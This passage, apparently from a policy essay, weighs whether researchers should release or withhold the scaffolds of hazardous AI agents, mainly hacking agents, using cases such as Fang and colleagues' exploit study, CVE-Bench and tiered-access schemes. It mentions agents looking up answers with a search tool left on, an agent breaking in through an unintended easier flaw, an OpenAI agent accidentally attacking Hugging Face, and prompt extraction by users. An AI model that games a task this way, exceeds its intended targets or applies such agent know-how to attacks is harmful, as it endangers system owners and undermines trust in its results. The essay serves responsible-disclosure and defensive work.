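To see how the three events combine, suppose that a leak takes two years on average and a newer model arrives after exactly 4.7 months. These numbers are invented but plausible. If 2 groups are trying to publish a rebuild, as in the example above, the expected delay is about 45 days and depends almost entirely on how soon one of them succeeds. If nobody is trying, the expected delay is about 130 days, and the newer model usually ends it. Interest from other researchers therefore shortens the delay more than anything else, and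 a paper on an impressive agent tends to attract it.

Withholding an agent delays a skilled attacker by at most the time they would need to write a substitute. Someone who could write one in 10 days loses at most 10 days, whether the public version arrives after 45 days or 130. The table gives rough estimates for an agent that consists of text and ordinary code and does something the free scaffolds cannot.

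| Attacker | Likely response to a missing scaffold | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| State agency | Builds its own or already has one | None to a few weeks |
| Skilled criminal | Writes a rough version or adapts a free one | Days to a few weeks |
| Unskilled user | Waits for a public rebuild or a better model | Weeks to about five months |
| Merely curious person | Loses interest | Often permanent, with little harm prevented |

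The third row matters most for the argument but has the least evidence. Nobody has followed a group of unskilled people to see what they do without a scaffold. Some would turn to fraud or another crime that needs no agent, so a delay of a few months could become permanent for them.

### The lag in open-weight models

An attacker also needs a capable model, preferably an open-weight one, which they can use without an account that a provider could ban. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how long open-weight models take to match the hacking ability of closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls.

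AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the main network simulation, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The gap between open and closed models had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune their scaffolds.

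The price of running the models is no obstacle to attackers. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. The safeguards built into the open models hardly interfered with the tests.

The gap may not stay at 4 to 7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI warns that its results do not predict when open models will match them. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, open models would do so between August and November. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the American government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K3 was still well below the newest closed models. Kimi K3 was released in July, slightly too early for this result to show whether the gap had widened.

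An attacker who needs both an open model and a scaffold waits for them at the same time, so withholding the scaffold causes a delay only if it is the last thing missing. Suppose an attacker cannot use a closed model without losing the account, and a strong enough open model is five months away. If a public rebuild of the scaffold appears after six weeks, withholding the original has not delayed this attacker at all. When Fang and colleagues published in 2024, their scaffold was not the last thing missing, because every open model they tried in it failed. The scaffold is more likely to be the last thing missing when a new agent already works with a free model.

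### When a short delay is worth having

AISI describes the months before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. Such a period is also called an adaptation buffer, the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when almost anyone can use it. Withholding a scaffold can lengthen the buffer a little, but how much that helps depends on what defenders do with the extra time.

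A short delay can help a great deal when a fix exists and people are installing it. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a Windows fix to 90% of an organisation's devices, and forces a restart on day 11. A two-week delay would cover most of those machines. For the Firefox flaws they studied, the median wait between the public code change and the release of a repaired browser was 19 days, so a two-week delay would end before half of the fixes had reached users. The PHP maintainers got the weeks they needed by keeping both the flaw and the exploit secret.

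A delay of a few weeks gives much less protection to medical devices and factory controls, which their owners may update only during fixed maintenance periods, or never. It also gives little protection against an agent that can attack many kinds of software, since no single fix would make the agent harmless. Defenders could use the time to run the agent on their own systems and fix the flaws it finds, but only if the researchers share the agent with them.

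## What withholding costs science and defence

Most people who read a paper about a hazardous agent mean no harm, but without the scaffold they cannot rerun the experiment to check the result. They may be unable to tell what caused the result, since the model, the prompt, the tools and the choice of task all affect it. They also cannot improve the agent or use it to test their own systems before an attacker does.

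Authors can reduce some of these losses without releasing anything that runs. Zhu and colleagues, for example, withheld the code for their team of hacking agents but reported how much each main part contributed, although readers had to take the measurements on trust.

### Did the agent work out its exploits or look them up?

Fang and colleagues reported in April 2024 that a GPT-4 agent could exploit 13 of 15 known flaws when given their public descriptions. Ten days later the security researcher Chris Rohlf challenged their conclusion in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He accepted that the agent might have broken in, but doubted that it had worked out how by itself from the descriptions, which is much harder than finding and running an existing exploit. The agent could search the web, and Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of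 them only a few lines long. The flaws' entries in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue, linked to these exploits.

Most of the flaws were too recent for GPT-4 to have memorised the attacks, but the agent could have read about them during the run. According to TechSpot's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself*, the agent needed both the descriptions and information from the links in them, which makes it more likely that it saw the exploits. Its near-total failure without the descriptions does not show whether it read about the attacks, because a description may help an agent understand a flaw or may just tell it what to search for.

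Rohlf could not find out which had happened, because the authors had released no prompts, code or outputs. He gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw, without web search, and it failed. The description lacked a detail that the public exploits contain, which could explain the failure, but so could the absence of the original scaffold.

He also found public exploits for only 11 flaws, while the agent succeeded on 13, so at least two of its successes were on flaws for which he had found none. The agent may have found exploits that he missed, or it may have done some of the work itself.

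Knowing which explanation is right helps predict what such an agent could do in the first hours after a fix comes out, before anyone has published an exploit. The owner of an unpatched website may not care, since real attackers can search the web too.

### What a fuller release would have settled

The agent's outputs would have answered Rohlf's main question by showing which pages it opened before each successful attack. Publishing them in full would have released working exploits, though many of those were already public. The authors could instead have reported only how often the agent opened a page containing an exploit. Such lookups are a realistic concern. In *Oh My Rogue Agent*, the security company ProjectDiscovery describes finding that its test agents had looked up answers with a search tool it had left on.

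Others could have used the code to repeat the experiment with web search switched off. Five attempts at each of 15 flaws, at the original average of $3.52 each, would cost about $264. The prompt would have shown whether the agent was given hints, and others could have tested whether a plainer one worked as well. Fang and colleagues could also have run both tests themselves and published the results while keeping the scaffold private.

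In their defence, Fang and colleagues withheld the prompt at OpenAI's request and offered it to people who asked, which Rohlf does not mention. With the prompt alone, Rohlf still would not have known what the agent had read, but his own test would have been better.

Three of the four authors later helped produce a much more open piece of work, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a test for hacking agents published with its data and code. It covers 40 critical flaws in free web applications. For each, the researchers supply a private copy of the vulnerable software, a program that checks whether an attack has succeeded, and an exploit that proves the flaw is real. Preparing one flaw took them between 5 and 24 hours. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the prompts of the three agents tested. One was an improved version of the team of agents whose code and prompts the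 group had withheld nine months earlier.

The researchers also learned things from the agents' records that the scores did not show. When they gave AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, the description of a flaw in a payroll program, it got in through a different, easier flaw. The team of agents owed much of its success against databases to sqlmap, a free tool that automates one common kind of attack. Rohlf had raised this possibility a year earlier in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), where he complained that the group's first hacking paper never compared its agent with tools such as sqlmap.

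Because CVE-Bench was open, other researchers could find its mistakes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) audits tests for agents, and applying its checklist to CVE-Bench reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes two later versions that corrected the scoring. The original paper also gives two success rates for the best agent when it had a description of the flaw, 13% in the introduction and 25% in the results. Readers can check which is right by running the test, which cost the researchers less than $100.

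CVE-Bench does not answer Rohlf's question, because Zhu and colleagues did not include the 91-line agent. That agent's 87% success rate is far higher than any in the first CVE-Bench results, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the difference comes from easier flaws, a better scaffold or the use of public exploits.

### A referee asks for the scaffold

Authors also withhold scaffolds for reasons other than safety, which harms science about as much. Google's ERA (Empirical Research Assistance) is a harmless system in which a language model writes programs for scientific tasks, such as forecasting hospital admissions. The scaffold runs each program, scores it and chooses which one the model tries to improve next. When the team submitted its paper to *Nature*, it released the programs ERA wrote but not the code that produced them.

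The referees disagreed about how much this mattered, according to the journal's published *Peer Review File*. One wrote that the omission prevented scientists from repeating the experiments or applying the method to new problems and was inconsistent with *Nature*'s standards, but did not consider it a reason to reject the paper. Another thought a programmer could reproduce the search from the paper's pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm.

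In February 2026 the corresponding author, Michael Brenner, supplied a reference version of the search code and wrote that it "enables replication of the paper results". Referee 6, who had helped with an earlier report, strongly disagreed, saying that the new code was a generic version of a freely available search method and that "precisely the substance of the system" was missing. The missing parts included the code that builds the prompts, the prompt templates for each task, and the software that runs and scores the programs. Referee 6 asked the team to release the full system or explain which parts it could not release and why.

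Brenner replied to other referees on 30 April, but the published correspondence contains no answer to Referee 6. The paper appeared on 19 May. The same day, Dorfman and Brenner (2026) announced in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that selected testers could try a tool built with the system. The public code, on Google Research's *ERA* page, now includes one complete example and notebooks for two of the paper's six scientific tasks. Someone with a new problem has to write the functions that prompt the model and score its programs.

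Brenner's team was more open about what caused its results. One referee asked whether ERA's search did better than letting the model make the same number of independent attempts and keeping the best. The team had already made a similar comparison on programming competitions, and it added one for two of the scientific tasks. Fang and colleagues could have answered Rohlf the same way, by running their agent without web search.

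### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published it in *Nature* in May 2024 without the code. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter to the journal by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, objected that this prevented other scientists from checking the work. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.

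Outsiders could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website that allowed ten predictions a day. It did not accept new drug-like molecules, so nobody outside the companies could test one of the AlphaFold 3 paper's central claims. Wankowicz and colleagues expected that turning the published pseudocode into a program of similar quality would take months.

After more than 500 people signed the letter, the developers promised to release the model for academic use within six months. They released the code in November 2024, though academics had to apply for the weights. The start-up Chai Discovery had already released a similar model, Chai-1, and a team at MIT released another, Boltz-1, that same month.

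These independent versions took about as long as the letter had predicted. But their makers had to train large models, which takes far more computing power than rewriting a prompt, so AlphaFold 3 is weak evidence of how quickly someone could rebuild an agent's scaffold. It is better evidence of how secrecy hinders science, because for about half a year biologists could not use the model on a large scale or test its usefulness for drug design.

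### Requests and replications

An offer to supply materials on request helps only if the authors keep it. In 2018 Victoria Stodden and colleagues tested such promises with 204 papers from the journal *Science*, which required authors to provide their data and code on request. They obtained materials for 44% of the papers and could reproduce the findings of 26%. Most of those materials were presumably harmless. Authors have a good reason to refuse strangers who ask for dangerous prompts, so the rate for those could be lower. It could also be higher, since a prompt is easier to find and send than an old dataset.

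Machine learning papers are often hard to reproduce from the text alone. *RECLAIM* (2026) cites a long-running effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the authors' code. *RECLAIM* also tested whether AI agents could reproduce papers. The best agent reproduced 41% of papers released with code, data and model weights, 27% of those without weights and 12% of those without code.

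The groups contained different papers, so missing code may not explain the whole drop from 41% to 12%. Authors who release no code may also write less complete papers or do experiments that are harder to repeat. Even with everything available, the best agent failed on most papers, so an agent's failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence that the result is wrong. Success rates also vary by agent, ranging from 23% to 53% in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026).

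A good description can sometimes replace the code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original data and methods descriptions from 48 social-science papers, but not the code or results. The agents largely recovered the published findings. Some failures came from the agents' mistakes, and others from details the papers had left out. People had already confirmed that these papers were reproducible, so a random sample would probably have produced more failures.

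None of these studies measures how often other researchers can repeat a result obtained with a hazardous agent. Such results may be hard to repeat, because scores can change considerably with the scaffold, and ChemCrow's developers warn that even their public package will not give the same results as their paper.

Missing details cause more trouble for a scientist than for an attacker. The scientist wants to know whether a particular agent did what its makers reported. If a rebuilt version scores lower, the scientist can't tell whether the original result was wrong or the new prompt is worse. The attacker only needs some agent that works on some target. Leaving out a prompt can therefore prevent a proper check for years while delaying an attacker by a few days.

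### Danger claims that nobody can check

Rohlf also argued that publishing such research without the supporting data could reinforce a "false narrative" that AI models are dangerous for computer security and must be controlled. A government that acted on a mistaken claim might restrict models that are more useful to defenders than to attackers.

Journalists drew very different conclusions from the study by Fang and colleagues. Gregory's article for IBM, *ChatGPT 4 can exploit 87% of one-day vulnerabilities*, called AI tools "very effective" at launching attacks. ITPro's *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* stressed that the agent usually failed without a description of the flaw. TechSpot's headline referred to zero-day flaws, although the study was about flaws that were already public.

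Withholding the scaffold made it harder for specialists to correct the public account, because they could not show how the agent had succeeded. But it did not cause all of this confusion. The paper reported the success rates with and without the descriptions, and publishing the agent's 91 lines of code would not have prevented careless headlines.

Withholding also made the claim too easy to dismiss. Rohlf had shown that the agent could have copied public exploits, but not that it had. He still concluded that the models of the time were not dangerous for computer security. Whatever GPT-4 could do in 2024, Anthropic has since reported that Claude Mythos Preview can write working exploits from security fixes. A government that had taken the earlier doubts as proof that there was no danger would have had less time to prepare.

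Although Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the 2026 dispute over the model was easier to examine because the software flaws and several rival models were public. AISLE and its critics could run their own tests on the same flaws. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, public discussion of AISLE's work still often went well beyond what the company had claimed, but access to the evidence let others point out the error within days or weeks.

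### What a private check can and cannot replace

Supporters of withholding can reply that the public does not need a scaffold if someone trustworthy has examined it. Coscientist's reviewers, for example, tried the agent through a web application. An evaluator with access to Fang and colleagues' records could have counted and published the number of runs in which the agent opened a page containing an exploit. That would have answered Rohlf's main objection without giving attackers anything new.

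However, the evaluator needs enough access to investigate the right question. Someone using an agent through a web page can see whether it completes a task, but usually can't switch off a tool or try a different prompt. Developers may also refuse access, as Dunbrack found with AlphaFold 3.

The verdict can depend heavily on who checks the code. The ERA referees reached very different conclusions about the same revised code. One ran the basic example and found it easy to understand, another judged the code sufficient without trying to run it, and Referee 6 thought the code was inadequate. Readers can compare these opinions because *Nature* published them. If the journal had asked only one referee and reported only whether the code passed, readers would not have known how much referees could disagree.

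A private check of an agent also goes out of date quickly. The best success rate in the first CVE-Bench paper was at most 25%, but less than a year later *CyberEvolver* listed a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The later test covered only 34 of the 40 flaws and used the original version of the benchmark, which overestimated performance, so the true improvement may have been smaller. Anyone can run a public test on a new model, but a private check stays current only if the evaluator keeps access to the agent and repeats the work.

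Even a thorough, regularly repeated check mainly helps people decide what to believe. It does not give programmers an agent to improve or companies a tool for finding their own weaknesses.

### The defenders' case for open tools

The best-known example of releasing security agents on purpose is the AI Cyber Challenge, which was run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and ended in August 2025. Seven finalist teams had built systems that search open-source software for flaws, prove that the flaws are real and write repairs. In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The finalists then released their systems as open-source software, so that maintainers of programs used by millions could run them without paying for a commercial product.

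Companies share such work too. In July 2026 the bank Capital One released VulnHunter, a scaffold for Claude Code that looks for flaws, fixes them and checks the repairs. PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, praised it as a careful attempt to turn a code-review method into something an agent can repeat, but noted that public evidence of how well it works was still limited.

Defenders benefit from having a variety of agents because different agents miss different flaws. *CWE-bench* (2026) tested eleven agents on finding and repairing flaws in real software without telling them what the flaws were. The best single agent solved 198 of the 250 tasks, and the three leading agents together solved 226. A withheld agent might find flaws that all the public ones miss, even if its average score is no better than theirs.

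Defenders also have reason to want tools they can use without someone else's permission. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent under test accidentally attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, safeguards on closed models hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, and an open model helped instead. That case involved access to a model rather than a scaffold, but a company that had to apply for a withheld scaffold in an emergency could face a similar delay.

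Attackers can also use open tools to find flaws, and a repair protects only people who install it. The AI Cyber Challenge is therefore better evidence for releasing tools that find and repair flaws together than for releasing an agent that only breaks in. Daniel Kang, who co-wrote the 2024 study, said in Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* that he was not sure it would help anyone stop attacks. He advised organisations to follow good security practice, which they could do without his agent.

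Rohlf argued that secrecy deprives defenders of information they need. But he also argued that a good defence never relies on knowing which tool an attacker will use, which makes the missing scaffold seem less important. Both claims can be true if defenders want the agent to test their own systems rather than to recognise an attacker's agent.

As free scaffolds spread, withholding one harms these defenders less and also hinders attackers less, because both groups can use the alternatives. A company that can download several good security agents loses little when a university team keeps a similar one private. But scientists who want to check a published result need the original agent, because they can't learn from another team's agent whether Fang and colleagues' agent worked out its exploits or looked them up.

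## Ways to share a scaffold with some people only

Authors can share a scaffold with scientists and defenders without giving it to everyone. They can release the code later, let people use the agent without receiving the code, show the code to a few examiners, or ask an outside organisation to decide who gets a copy.

### Releasing the code later

The simplest restriction is to delay release. The code stays private until a set date or until a fix is in place, so nobody has to check applicants. After release, anyone can verify the whole result.

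Microsoft researchers used a delay of this kind after finding, in late 2023, that AI software could redesign toxins so that DNA-synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, often missed them when screening orders for dangerous sequences. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers worked confidentially on the problem for ten months with companies, biosecurity groups and officials, and went public only when fixes were in wide use. Bruce Wittmann, who led the study, said in a Microsoft podcast that the main screening programs had a first fix within a week or two.

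But a fix can go out of date. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA-synthesis company that took part, said in the podcast that the design tools in the study were already two years old and that he would like to see the study repeated every six months. Authors who promise to publish "after the fix" should check that the fix still works on the day they publish.

A delay can also become permanent if the condition for ending it is vague. The Coscientist team, for example, promised to release its code after the United States had regulated AI. A fixed date avoids that problem, but the release then goes ahead even if no one has installed the fix.

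### Running the agent as a service

The authors can instead keep the code on their own computers and let approved people send it tasks. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends this for software that makes biological predictions or designs. The report is for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security. The host decides who can use the tool, logs what they do, and can investigate unusual numbers or patterns of requests. It also keeps control of safeguards that anyone with a full copy could remove. A service can reach more people than open code, because many biologists lack the computers or skills to run a model themselves.

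Some organisations already work this way. The research organisation Biohub has a form, *Request for Research Access*, for scientists who want to use restricted keywords or sequences on its platform. Approval can take up to 30 days. In OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, organisations describe themselves and their planned uses.

Logs help only if the host can recognise misuse. *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that this is especially hard in biology, because software cannot reliably predict what a new protein will do. It proposes that research institutions vouch for their own scientists, as part of a system that also screens the tool's output and monitors how people use it.

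The host of a hacking agent can see which system the agent is attacking, but not whether the user has permission to attack it. A careless host could keep all its code secret and still break into systems for strangers. It would be safer to let the agent attack only copies of software that the host has set up. That is enough for someone checking a published result, but not for a company that wants to test its own network.

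Scientists learn more from a service if they can switch off individual tools, as Rohlf would have needed to do with the web search in Fang and colleagues' agent. Users may trick the model into repeating its prompt, so a service protects tool wrappers and orchestration code better than prompts. Once the researchers stop paying for the computers that run the service, nobody can use it to check their results.

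### Showing the scaffold to reviewers or a government institute

Fewer people see the scaffold if only examiners have access. The examiners could be a journal's reviewers, but editors choose reviewers for their knowledge of the subject and do not normally run security checks on them. They could also be staff at a body such as the UK AI Security Institute, who are used to handling dangerous material and can compare the agent with others they have tested.

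The examiners can verify a lot if they have the code and time to run it. But they may get too little access, as with AlphaFold 3, or they may disagree, as with ERA. A government institute cannot test every agent that universities build, and scientists may hesitate to give a hacking tool to another country's government.

### The IBBIS arrangement

Tiered access run by a third party is meant to serve more people than a private examination does. The best-developed example comes from the protein-design study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, October 2025). Wittmann and colleagues had asked government agencies and biosecurity experts what to publish and received contradictory advice. They left out some sensitive details and explained why, but the journal's reviewers asked for them. The team then arranged for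 the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, to hold the material and decide who could have it.

Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS explained in the Microsoft podcast how they had sorted it. For each item, they asked whether publication would make harm any easier than it already was with free tools. Much of the material passed this test, so the *Science* paper contains considerably more than the preprint of December 2024. The rest went into three tiers:

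- The lowest tier contains the redesigned protein sequences.
- The middle tier adds whether the screening software caught each sequence.
- The highest tier contains the code that produced the results.

The top tier is the part of the study most like an agent's scaffold. Its code ties together open-source tools, so a skilled person could build something similar, but Alexanian thought that having it ready to run might make things much easier for a malicious person. Authors who withhold a scaffold make the same judgement, and no one has measured how much time the finished code would save in either case.

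Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms and varies with what they will receive. Alexanian said that IBBIS expects to approve most people who have a reason to use the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. Anyone it turns down gets a list of reasons and can respond.

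Microsoft also says that IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides. No date is set, so someone has to decide when that has happened. Another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can't continue, and an endowment from Microsoft pays for storage and review indefinitely. The American government had no such system in 2012, when it wanted to give the bird flu methods only to people who needed them.

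Approved scientists can rerun the study and build on it, which they could not do with only a summary. The non-disclosure terms could make it awkward to publish a criticism that depends on a restricted detail. An approved person could also leak the files, and the committee would have no way to retrieve them.

*Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. Microsoft's account gives no figures for applications, approvals or waiting times, so there is little evidence of how well the arrangement works. Wittmann said the team wrote the paper within a month, then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to publish and how. He and Alexanian both hope the example will save others most of that time.

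### Proposals to make managed access routine

Carter and Butchello want developers to choose restrictions by risk level instead of inventing an arrangement for each project. Their framework, summarised below, sets stricter conditions for people who want a full copy of a tool than for those who use it through a service.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who can have a full copy | Who can use a hosted version |
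|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of many proteins or genomes, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that avoid existing immunity | Such users with a reason to have it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
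| 4, high | Trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and new laboratory data about their variants | Such users with a specific project that needs it | Such users with a reason to use it |

If users only have to be identifiable and legitimate, an institutional email address may be enough. If they must also have a reason for wanting access, the developer might also hold a video call with them or ask for government identification or publications. If they must have a specific project, the developer could ask for grant documents or contact someone else at the institution.

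The framework would need some changes for scaffolds. Someone who obtains a biological model's code and training data may still lack the computing power to train it, so a developer can sometimes release both and keep the trained model private. A scaffold needs no training, so a leaked copy works once someone connects it to a suitable model. Carter and Butchello also set their levels for tools that exist only on a computer, and they suggest extra oversight for tools that control laboratory equipment, as Coscientist does.

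Checks on applicants can be unfair. Carter and Butchello warn that the usual signs of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, especially in the Global South. Independent security researchers, who may have no institution, would have similar trouble. Some scientists may also be afraid to identify themselves because they could lose funding or face intimidation over their research interests.

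Someone has to keep checking applicants for as long as access is restricted. In June 2026, PhysioNet's *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access* (2026) warned applicants for its medical data to expect significant delays because of staffing changes in the research group that runs PhysioNet. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by an academic at the University of Virginia, points out that universities reward scientists for open code, while a managed service is expensive to maintain. A research team with a two-year grant is poorly placed to run such a service, which is a good argument for having a third party with its own funding run it.

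Delays in granting access could matter most in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how restrictions on virus data would have affected the early days of the pandemic. A scheme for sharing scaffolds would need a fast way to grant access in emergencies such as the attack on Hugging Face.

Scientists generally have to meet strict criteria to use human genome data, according to Carter and Butchello, but few developers of biological AI models have added protections. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* cites a survey of more than 1,100 biological AI models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse, and no law requires one. NTI plans to define its risk tiers more clearly and build a demonstration platform with partners. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, is designing tiered access to the data and AI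 tools in its Pandemic Preparedness Engine. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access to American biological data, partly because so much of it is in separate, incompatible collections. A common system of checks could therefore give more people access to some data, as well as restrict access.

### What journals and conferences require

Authors who share their code with only some people also need a publisher that accepts this. The main policies allow it but differ in how much they require in return.

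| Publisher | What authors normally have to share | Can they withhold code for safety? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLOS Biology* | All code of their own that others need to replicate the findings | Yes, the policy names dual-use concerns | An editor |
| *Nature* | Code that is central to the paper's claims | In practice, yes | The editors |
| USENIX Security | Data, scripts, programs and source code | Yes, for some ethical concerns, such as exploits for unfixed flaws | The conference's chairs and reviewers |

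PLOS Biology's *Code Availability* policy, which applies to manuscripts submitted since 1 January 2026, has the most detailed exemption. Authors must request it when they submit the paper. The journal recommends putting restricted code in a repository that controls access. If that is impossible, the authors should name a third party, such as a committee at their institution, and cannot list only themselves as contacts. Fang and colleagues' offer to supply their prompt themselves would not meet this standard. Reviewers can receive private links to the code, but the journal may still reject a paper if the code is essential and the authors can't share it. The policy does not mention prompts, so an editor would have to decide whether they count as code.

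*Nature* asks authors to disclose restrictions on their code when they submit a paper, and gives its editors much discretion over what to accept. The editors published Coscientist with a simplified version of its code and AlphaFold 3 without any code. Authors can't predict from these two cases what the editors will accept next time, and the referees who disagreed about ERA couldn't either.

USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, is stricter about partial releases. Its 2025 *Announcement and Call for Papers* introduced a policy requiring authors to make their results available or explain why they can't. For 2026, authors had to provide their materials during review or justify the omission in an appendix. They may withhold materials because of licences, confidentiality agreements or some ethical concerns, but are expected to publish whatever those reasons don't cover. For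 example, a team with a hacking agent could withhold a working exploit for an unfixed flaw, but would need a separate reason to withhold the loop that runs the agent.

Before final papers are due, a conference committee also checks for the materials that authors promised to share. Papers that fail the check lose their place at the conference, according to secartifacts' *Submission instructions*. Authors must give a reason for withholding materials, which the chairs can reject, and those unsure whether their reason is good enough can ask the chairs in advance. Because the chairs judge each case, two teams with similar agents might receive different answers.

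### Deciding what to release

As an example of how a team might choose among these options, suppose that university researchers have built an agent that finds flaws in an industrial controller, a small computer that runs the pumps and valves in water plants. The scaffold consists of an ordinary agent loop, a two-page prompt and a tool wrapper that lets the model exchange messages with the controller. The agent has found six serious flaws.

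The researchers first test how much their paper reveals by giving the draft to a colleague who has never seen the code and asking them to rebuild the agent. After two weeks the colleague has a loop and a prompt that work about as well as the originals, but no working wrapper. The controller's maker has never published its message format, which took the researchers four months to work out. Withholding the loop or the prompt would therefore delay an outsider by two weeks at most, while withholding the wrapper might delay one by months.

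They then run the same model, with the same budget, in a plain ReAct loop with a terminal and a copy of the controller's software, and it finds one of the six flaws. When they add only the wrapper, which is the hardest part of the scaffold to rebuild, the model finds five, so the wrapper provides nearly all of the scaffold's advantage.

The maker has fixed all six flaws, but water plants usually install updates during a yearly shutdown, and the maker expects it to take ten months for most of them to install the fixes. The wrapper also works on the maker's other controllers, where the agent may find flaws that nobody has fixed.

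To decide who needs the code, the researchers list everyone a release could affect, as Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* suggests. The maker needs the wrapper to test its other products. The national agency that handles computer emergencies and security staff at the larger water plants could use it, and two research groups want to check the results. People who drink the water have the most to lose from an attack but no use for the code. That leaves perhaps 40 organisations, few enough for someone to check each one.

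The researchers decide to publish the paper with the loop, the prompt, the results of the plain scaffold and records of the agent's runs with the working exploits removed. They give the wrapper to the maker immediately and deposit a copy with the national agency, which checks where applicants work and has them sign an agreement not to share it. The wrapper becomes public 12 months after the paper, which leaves a two-month margin after the expected shutdowns. If someone else publishes an equally good wrapper sooner, the restriction ends then. The agency can extend the restriction once, by six months, if it publishes a reason.

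This decision would be different if the plain scaffold had found, say, five of the six flaws without the wrapper. Anyone with the same model could then find most of them without reading the paper, and restricting the wrapper would inconvenience the two research groups for almost no benefit. In that case, the researchers should publish all the code with the paper and withhold only the exploits until the shutdowns are over. They would do more good by persuading the plants to install the fix early than by running an application process.

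Now suppose the plain scaffold finds only one flaw, as before, but it can't be fixed. The controllers are too old to accept updates, and the plants will take 15 years to replace them. Releasing the wrapper after 12 months would give attackers a tool while nearly all the controllers were still vulnerable. The researchers should leave the controller's name out of the paper and give the wrapper only to the maker, the agency and plants that can use it to protect themselves, such as by cutting the controllers off from outside networks. An independent evaluator should test the agent and publish the scores, because other scientists may have to wait years for the code. The agency would review the restriction every year, instead of setting a fixed end date, and publish its reasons for continuing it. It would release the wrapper once few of the old controllers were left, or once an equally good wrapper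 was public and secrecy no longer protected them.
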